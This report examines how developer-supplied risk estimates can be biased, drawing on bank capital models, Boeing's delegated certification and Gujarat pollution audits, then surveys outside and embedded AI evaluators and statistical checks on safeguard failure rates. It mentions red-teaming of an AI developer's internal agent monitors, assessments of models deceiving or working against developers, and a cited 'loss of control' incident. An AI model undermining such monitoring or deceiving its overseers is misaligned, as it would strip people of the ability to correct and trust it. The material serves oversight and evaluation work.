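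Banks underestimated default rates the most, proportionally, where doing so reduced their required capital the most. Under the Basel formula, lowering a small default probability reduces required capital much more than lowering a large one by the same amount. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks put the average default rate at 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted, almost nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Behn and colleagues calculated that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed 34.7 billion euros more capital, an increase of 76%.

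The study does not claim that the banks committed fraud. Risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when supervisors approved a model, and the underestimation was worse for loans granted after the rules changed. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that the people setting prices knew something the models left out, though interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample.

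Competition between banks could also have produced low estimates without any dishonesty. Suppose five banks' models put a company's chance of default at 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. The bank with the 1% estimate can offer the best terms, so it makes the loan, and supervisors then see a loan with a 1% estimate although the five estimates averaged 2%. Similarly, an AI developer that tests several versions of a safeguard and launches the one with the best score can overestimate how well it works, because part of that score is probably luck.

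Prior approval didn't prevent any of this. Supervisors assessed hundreds of models one at a time, and each model covered too few defaults for them to detect a modest bias quickly.

### Several banks, one borrower

Banks often share a large loan, and US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these reports to compare 15 banks' estimates for the same borrowers in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the loan, and another's were 69% above it.

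Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of borrowers' default probability were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The estimate for a typical borrower was 0.7%, so if one bank reported that figure, a bank with a ratio three points lower might have reported roughly 0.5%. The pattern was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, whose published accounts leave less room for judgement.

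This design doesn't show which bank was right, since Plosser and Santos didn't compare the estimates with defaults. It also needs many loans that several banks have rated. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often disagreed widely about the same loan, but that only a few gave consistently high or low estimates. So if two AI developers' staff rated one model differently, that alone would be weak evidence of bias, and a consistent difference across dozens of models would be stronger evidence.

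### Back-testing

Back-testing means comparing past estimates with what happened. Regulators have used it on banks' trading desks, which report a figure called value-at-risk. A 99% daily value-at-risk of $100 million means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studies Basel rules that set a bank's capital requirement at its value-at-risk times a multiplier, which depended on the number of exceptions in the past year. According to the paper, the multiplier was 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.4 at five, 3.75 at eight and 4 at ten or more.

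In a simplified example, a bank whose true value-at-risk is $100 million needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If its gains and losses follow a bell curve, it will lose more than $80 million about eight times a year. These exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75 and the requirement to $300 million, the same as if the bank had reported honestly. The penalty only cancels the saving, and it arrives only after the exceptions have accumulated. A harsher scale would deter more banks, but it would also hurt honest ones, since even a bank with a perfect model has five or more exceptions in about one year in nine.

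Regulators do impose the penalty. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported one case.

Begley and colleagues studied 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. On average, the banks had 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate reports would produce. But the rate rose from 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis to 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. Sudden market turmoil explains part of that rise, but not why banks that were short of capital had more exceptions. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after allowing for differences between banks and for market-wide shocks.

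Banks just past the penalty's threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank past the threshold has already borne much of the penalty for crossing it, and so has less to lose from under-reporting again. Banks past the threshold may also have worse models, although a nearly fivefold difference is a lot to explain that way.

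Banks thus understated their risk most when they could least afford to report it. Similarly, an AI developer's estimates may need the closest scrutiny when the developer is short of money or about to lose its lead, although it also has the least time for scrutiny then.

### Effective challenge in 2026

US bank regulators also expect banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", a term from their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that guidance but kept the idea. Effective challenge calls for objective reviewers with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to analyse a model critically and get it changed. By that test, Anthropic's internal reviewers have the expertise but lack full independence because they are shareholders. When a model relies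 heavily on expert judgement, the agencies recommend testing that judgement by comparing the model's results with real outcomes.

The new version is softer than the term suggests. Regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. So even the supervisors with the most practice at checking other people's models have still not settled how to check generative AI and AI agents.

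### Capital floors

When supervisors can't trust a model, they can limit how much it affects the result. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, a bank's own models may not reduce its total capital requirement below 72.5% of the amount calculated with the standard formula. Countries have been phasing in this floor on different schedules.

Suppose the standard formula requires 100 million euros of capital, which puts the floor at 72.5 million. A bank whose honest estimate is 90 million can lower its requirement by at most 17.5 million by understating its risk. A bank whose honest estimate is 60 million must still hold 72.5 million, so it gains nothing by understating its risk. The floor limits the damage from a bad model, but it also overrides some good ones.

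Floors on single inputs are easier to get around. The 2017 reforms bar banks from estimating a company's probability of default at less than 0.05%. In the German data, the average estimate in the safest quarter of loans was 0.06%, so this floor would have raised it only slightly, even though the actual default rate was 0.53%.

The leverage ratio is a cruder safeguard that compares capital with total assets, regardless of their risk. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes it as a back-up and sense check for models, because it starts to constrain a bank that gives too many assets a low risk weight. On its own, it would require as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which was the weakness of Basel I.

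In the theoretical model of *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), raising the minimum capital ratio to make up for banks' untrustworthy risk models reduces lending, which leads more banks to adopt optimistic risk models.

For AI, a floor would be a set of safeguards that every model above a certain size must have, whatever its developer's staff conclude about the risk. Anthropic did something similar when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. A floor makes the staff's estimate, and any bias in it, matter less. The drawback is that users of harmless models would also have to put up with filters and account checks they don't need.

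### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, a company runs a unit whose members stay on its payroll but act for the FAA when they find that a design or an aircraft meets the rules. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members when the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw it had roughly 40 staff.

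The FAA chooses what to delegate, and it can delegate more as a project goes on. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had kept this test from the FAA. The pilots' response time was a parameter like *p* in the earlier example, because people inside the company had evidence about it that the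 regulator lacked.

Boeing surveyed its authorised staff in November 2016, while it was still certifying the aircraft. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures, which the House committee made public, don't show how many findings were wrong, since an engineer under pressure may still sign only what she believes. But they suggest that some of the staff the FAA relied on to speak up were worried about doing so.

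Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a company's unit, a decision previously left largely to the company. The law requires the FAA to give members an adviser at the agency they can consult directly, and it lets the agency fine a manufacturer's supervisors who interfere with members' work. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and ordered an expert review of companies that hold this authority.

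The evidence on whether the law worked is mixed and much weaker than the evidence on banks. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 members of Boeing's unit, and about a third described problems with their independence. With so few interviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so the result can't show whether independence had improved or worsened since 2016. Most of the law's changes had also barely begun by then.

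The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit's management in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing, partly because an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft didn't comply.

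That incident took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so such pressure continued about three years after the law passed. But the FAA found out and had a rule to enforce. If a manager at an AI developer presses an evaluator to lower a risk rating, the evaluator has no comparable status to invoke, because she isn't acting for a regulator. The Boeing panel's finding on pay also applies to her. Even with a separate manager and a formal right to refuse, she isn't fully independent while people who want the launch can affect her bonus.

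### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy by assigning it at random, unlike the banking studies and the Boeing surveys.

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute need an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the factory three times, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. The fee was often less than a proper audit would have cost.

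The four economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. In a randomly chosen half, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of these factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched these re-checks.

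Under the old arrangement, audit reports greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Many of them worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully for the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

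The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a factory in the middle to about the 42nd percentile of the old distribution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to fine or shut down if it received an accurate report. Truthful audits might not have had this effect if they had gone to somebody with no power to act.

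The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Auditors may have become truthful because the factory no longer chose or paid them, because the higher fee covered the cost of real measurements, or because they expected someone to check their work. The pay for accuracy began a year later, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a year's experience with the re-checks. An AI developer that let someone else pick its outside reviewers, but still paid them itself and let nobody repeat their tests, would have adopted only one of the changes and could not count on an 80% improvement.

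More inspection alone seems to be a poor substitute. In a related experiment, published in 2018, the same economists and the regulator sent government inspectors to some factories much more often, but average pollution hardly changed. In 2015 the regulator rewrote its audit rules to assign auditors at random.

### Which tools need outcomes to check against

Back-testing works on trading desks because each desk produces about 250 results a year, so a regulator can expect two or three exceptions even from an accurate 1% estimate. If five developers each accurately put the chance of a catastrophe from their models at one in 1,000 a year, a regulator could expect two or three catastrophes in about 500 years. The German study also needed a record of defaults to show which of the banks' estimates were too low.

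Comparing several estimates of the same risk doesn't require outcome data. It can show that the people with the most to gain give the lowest figures, as Plosser and Santos found, but not what the right figure is. Floors and legal protection for the people who sign also take effect without outcome data, though it is hard to know how high to set a floor for a danger that has never occurred.

Present facts can be audited without waiting for harm to occur. The engineering colleges in Gujarat only had to measure whether a chimney's emissions were above the limit that day. Much of what goes into an AI developer's risk estimate is a fact of this kind, such as whether monitoring was switched on, how many tests the company ran before it reported one, or what 16 employees wrote on a form. If a developer reports that two of 200 attacks on a safeguard succeeded, somebody else can run another 200 the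 following week.

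## Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers can repeat a developer's tests only if the developer gives them access to the model, so they can check only what the company agrees to show them. METR, the nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, has worked under nearly every kind of access agreement.

| What the reviewer does | Example | What the reviewer sees | Who controls publication | Timing |
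|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's argument | METR on part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | The report, plus drafts and answers under a non-disclosure agreement | METR, but Anthropic could veto | Three months after the launch |
| Tests the model | Outside teams on GPT-5 | The model, often an early version | Depends on the contract | Before the launch |
| Writes a separate assessment | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal models, their raw reasoning, private facts | METR, but each developer approved what it disclosed | Not tied to a launch |
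| Works inside the company | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Continuing |

METR doesn't charge developers for this work.

### Reading the developer's argument

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 in October 2025. According to METR, much of the evidence for the pilot was public. The evidence included test results, the behaviour of models already in use, and trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave to test whether their methods detect the misbehaviour. METR published a review of the report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and a review of the section on automated research in May.

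A reviewer in this position can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but she has to trust that the evidence is complete. Suppose a developer reports that two of 200 attacks on a safeguard succeeded. She can ask how the testers counted partial successes, but she can't discover that another team ran 300 more attacks that nobody mentioned. METR acknowledged after the pilot that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

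Anthropic could have blocked the May review but didn't, although METR (2026) found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That counts in the company's favour. But a veto can distort the public record even if developers rarely use it. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. The public then sees eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, when 60% of the original ten were. Reviewers may also soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and readers can't detect that.

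### Testing the model

Reviewers who test a model themselves get evidence that doesn't come from the developer's staff. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived people or undermined oversight, and how well it planned laboratory work and cyberattacks.

The version that customers get may differ from the one that outsiders tested. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a warning from the evaluators of GPT-4, whose team later became METR, that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version. The evaluators also wanted to train the model further themselves, which can bring out abilities it doesn't show when simply asked.

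Outside testers are also limited by time. Some have had less than a week before a launch, and others more than 20 working days. A team with four times as long can make about four times as many attacks on a safeguard. If every attack fails, the highest success rate the team can't rule out is about a quarter of what it would be with the shorter time.

Outsiders can test a company's safeguards as well as its models. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Without that test, the estimated probability that monitoring fails would have rested on the judgement of Anthropic's own staff.

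### Writing a separate assessment

A reviewer who reads a risk report starts from the developer's account of what could go wrong, but METR made its own assessment for the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR says it wrote a private report for each of the four developers, the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and it then wrote the public report. It assessed companies instead of single models and intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of launches. The assessment can therefore cover models that a company uses only internally, and the reviewers have no launch date to meet.

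METR may have relied on facts that it can't print without the developers' approval, which limits what readers can check. Because participation is voluntary, the exercise can also lose the companies that most need it. If a developer could read its private report and then drop out quietly, the public report would cover only the developers content with what they had read. Announcing the participants before the work starts would prevent quiet withdrawals.

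Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, sees a use for outside reviewers who can study the confidential details of a developer's training and publish only their conclusions. The developer can't publish those details itself, and outsiders have little reason to accept its assurance alone that nothing went wrong. Specialist reviewers can also spread the cost of their expertise over several developers, but only if reviews become normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative company.

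### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for evaluators who work inside developers and can publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, said that as late as 5 October both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

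The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff can tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

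So far only METR has these terms, which make up the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says it wants to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides get used to each other. This gives Anthropic the most control over new reviewers, who have had little time to become friendly with its staff.

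The six METR evaluators at Anthropic can't share their work with other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets and makes it easier for METR to work at OpenAI too. But it also means the team can't ask METR colleagues at other developers whether something it notices is normal there.

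Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but grants that the parallel is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whereas six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time just keeping up with what they are given to read.

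Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of the team's six members. If a single document in Anthropic's files revealed a serious problem, and the team had time to read only a random fifth of the files, it would have an 80% chance of missing the problem. But the team doesn't have to read at random if employees tell it where to look. Samuel Bowman's team found the untracked file permissions by talking to hundreds of colleagues, so talking freely with employees may help an evaluator more than access to another database.

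### OpenAI's four assessors

METR and Redwood Research had already worked inside OpenAI twice in 2026. They planned to spend two days there investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

The other visit was a three-week pilot that ended on 11 August. Each of the two organisations sent one researcher, who was accompanied on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The organisations could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, but they expected more transparency in future.

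In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

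Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developer and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

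Agreeing on the scope in advance makes a four-month project manageable and lets Apollo say exactly which claims it has checked. But it also means the review relies on OpenAI's view of where the danger lies, which proved wrong in the Hugging Face attack.

Critics said the programme falls short of Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he agrees that it does not meet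 the promise.

### What employees can tell Apollo

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

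These rules do little harm when an employee reports something that left a record. If she tells Apollo that monitoring was off for two weeks in September, Apollo knows which logs to ask for and, if they show the gap, can publish the finding without any help from OpenAI.

An employee's opinion about risk is harder to verify than a fact such as a broken monitor. If she thinks the official failure rate of a safeguard is too low, new tests may not settle the matter, and no log can confirm what she believes. Only OpenAI could attest that one of its researchers rejects the official figure, and it has little reason to do so. The public could therefore learn from Apollo's report that a monitor was broken, but probably not that several researchers thought the risk rating was too low.

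Apollo's right to disclose a refusal partly makes up for this. Readers who learn that OpenAI would not confirm a statement may suspect that it was unfavorable, just as they might if a company withheld a known test result. But OpenAI might also refuse in order to protect a trade secret. The number of refusals alone wouldn't show which reason applied, so Apollo would have to describe the subject of each statement for readers to learn much from the refusals.

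Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked. If Apollo can speak to ten approved employees and only two of them work on monitoring, managers can easily guess where a complaint about monitoring came from. The October dismissals, two of which involved contacts with outsiders, give employees reason to be careful.

A lack of complaints in staff interviews is weaker evidence when the developer chooses the interviewees. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers think a rating is too low. If Apollo interviewed ten of the 100 at random, it would have only about a 2% chance of meeting none of the 30, so ten interviews without complaints would be strong evidence that few researchers disagree with the rating. If OpenAI picked the ten, the same interviews would be much weaker evidence, even if it picked them purely for their expertise. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to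 people not yet on the list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Under METR's proposal of 14 October, developers would allow private interviews with staff.

### Who pays the reviewer

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's agreement with the consulting company Accenture is in some tension with these standards. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic would pay for the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

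Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It also grants that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). For now, Accenture is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors before the experiment, when the factories chose and paid them. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the products it will be testing.

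On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they want evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the developers, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture meets the condition on ownership but would struggle to meet the one on other business. Its fee may be fixed, but its income still depends on its findings if Anthropic can decline to renew the contract after a harsh report.

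Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Accenture also plans to work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If five developers paid it equal fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of that income, rather than all of it as with a single client, but a reputation for harshness might put off the other four. With a common pool, developers would pay into the pool regardless of what the evaluators found, and somebody else would assign the evaluators, as the experimenters and the regulator did in Gujarat.

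METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it pays for its work at Anthropic itself. But developers have given it free computing credits in the past. More importantly, it can't do its job without access that only they can provide. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost".

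The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the fear of losing access can influence how outside reviewers write, even when they have no fee to lose. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing decisions reflected a worry that developers would stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

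David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence on other grounds, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, and people move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. An evaluator who owns no shares in the company she evaluates can still hope for a job there, with equity. US law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce this conflict of interest but make them harder to recruit, since many qualified people want to keep the option of working for a developer.

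### Low stakes so far

Outside review has worked fairly well so far, as in METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey. A detailed risk report and a reviewer with moderate access can probably give the public a reasonably accurate picture of the risk, as long as nobody at the developer lies to the reviewer, and few people have a reason to lie when the risk is low.

METR's May review agreed with the rating itself, so it caused Anthropic only some embarrassment. A reviewer who concluded that the next model was too dangerous to launch would threaten billions in revenue. In the earlier algebra, a larger stake shifts estimates further, and it would likewise shift the developer's decisions about which documents to show a reviewer, which staff she can meet and whom to invite next time. The developer could also choose a more lenient reviewer from the start, who might need no pressure.

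The announced terms don't let evaluators stop a launch. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the safety of its models remains the company's own responsibility, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement internal processes but don't replace them. A reviewer's power comes from publication. A public finding of high risk would alarm customers and investors, and lawyers could cite it if the model later caused harm. Reviewers have the most power if they can publish before the launch, but METR's May review came three months after the launch.

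### Audits and the law

A developer can stop inviting reviewers unless a law requires it to accept them. Trump and leading AI executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but leaves open how companies should conduct the reviews. OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

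California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 provides for compulsory outside audits of large frontier developers. Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors themselves. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers would then want certification for the legal protection, and if they could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers might compete by being lenient.

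Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to letting qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models before launch. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a company to show it meets its duties under the AI Act.

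Lawsuits are another way for outsiders to get information from a company. In November California sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath, including staff the company had not approved for interviews. But this happens only after something has gone wrong, and most of what the parties exchange may never become public.

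Compulsory audits can still be dishonest. Gujarat's factories already had to have audits before the experiment, and the reports greatly understated pollution. A law that requires audits also has to settle who appoints the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

Congress could also override what the states decide. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that it would pre-empt significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model, although he acknowledged that it had good provisions. Mowshowitz found it stronger than another proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. Given how much state law it would displace, he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

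## Which developer-supplied numbers can be checked, and how

The earlier four-input example used ten attempts a year, a 0.3 chance of passing the account checks, a probability *p* that the safeguards fail and a 0.2 chance that harm follows. A reviewer can estimate *p* by attacking the safeguards herself and counting how often they fail. She can check the number of attempts by searching the developer's logs for people who tried to misuse the model, though the logs will omit anyone the developer failed to notice. She can't use tests or logs to check the chance that harm follows, because it depends on the skill, money and luck of the person who has the dangerous instructions.

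| How an outsider can check the number | Examples | Who should supply it | Who should check it | What to use if nobody can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure it again | Task success; safeguard failure under test; share of planted violations that monitoring misses | The developer's test team | Outside testers with the same version of the model | The highest rate that the reviewer's own trials leave open |
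| Reconstruct it from records | Share of use monitored; incident counts; response times | The developer's security and engineering staff | An auditor who chooses which logs to read | The worst figure consistent with the surviving records |
| Compare judgements | What the model could do with three more months of tooling; whether test behaviour carries over to real use | Developer staff and an outside panel, separately | Nobody can test it yet, so each group examines the other's reasons | A cautious bound, or a range that includes both groups' answers |

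*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Some of them wanted a similar division of labour, in which developers would build at least the basic risk model and outside evaluators would test, challenge or extend it with their own information. Participants also thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer it provides services to.

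### Measuring a number again

Suppose the developer says its safeguards fail 1% of the time, which gives 0.006 harmful events a year. A reviewer makes 60 attempts to get past them, and all 60 fail. At the 95% level used earlier for Anthropic's staff survey, the highest failure rate that *n* clean trials can't rule out is the one where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For more than about 30 trials, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

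| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate she can't rule out | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.006 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0006 |

Her 60 clean trials are consistent with the developer's estimate. If the true rate were 1%, she would see a clean run of 60 about 55% of the time. But 60 trials are too few to show that the rate is as low as 1%, so the figure outsiders can rely on is 0.03 events a year, five times the developer's. She could confirm the developer's number with 300 clean trials, so the figure outsiders can use depends on how much access she has.

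She may not have to run all 300 herself. If the developer has logs of another 240 clean attempts, and she can confirm that nobody left out the failures, she can count those too. A single failure among the 300 would raise her limit to about 1.6%.

The 5% cut-off is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the reviewer would need about 460 clean trials to support a rate of 1% or lower.

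Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. It can also overstate the failure rate of good safeguards, which may be far below 5%. But the developer can fix that by letting the reviewer run more trials, so missing evidence counts against the developer, who can supply it.

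### What counts as a trial

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's trials resemble real attempts. In the example, *p* is the chance that a person who has an account eventually gets past the safeguards, so each trial must represent everything that person would try in a year. If the reviewer counts each message as a trial instead, she can badly underestimate *p*. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Using 63% for *p* in the example would give 0.38 harmful events a year.

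Real attackers may also know techniques that the testers don't. Suppose one attacker in ten uses a method that no tester tried and that always works. If the safeguards fail 1% of the time against everyone else, the overall failure rate is about 11%, and the expected number of harmful events is about 0.065 a year. The 300 clean trials would not have revealed this. Trials with 300 slight variations on one prompt would not reveal it either, and they would give the reviewer little more information than a handful of different prompts.

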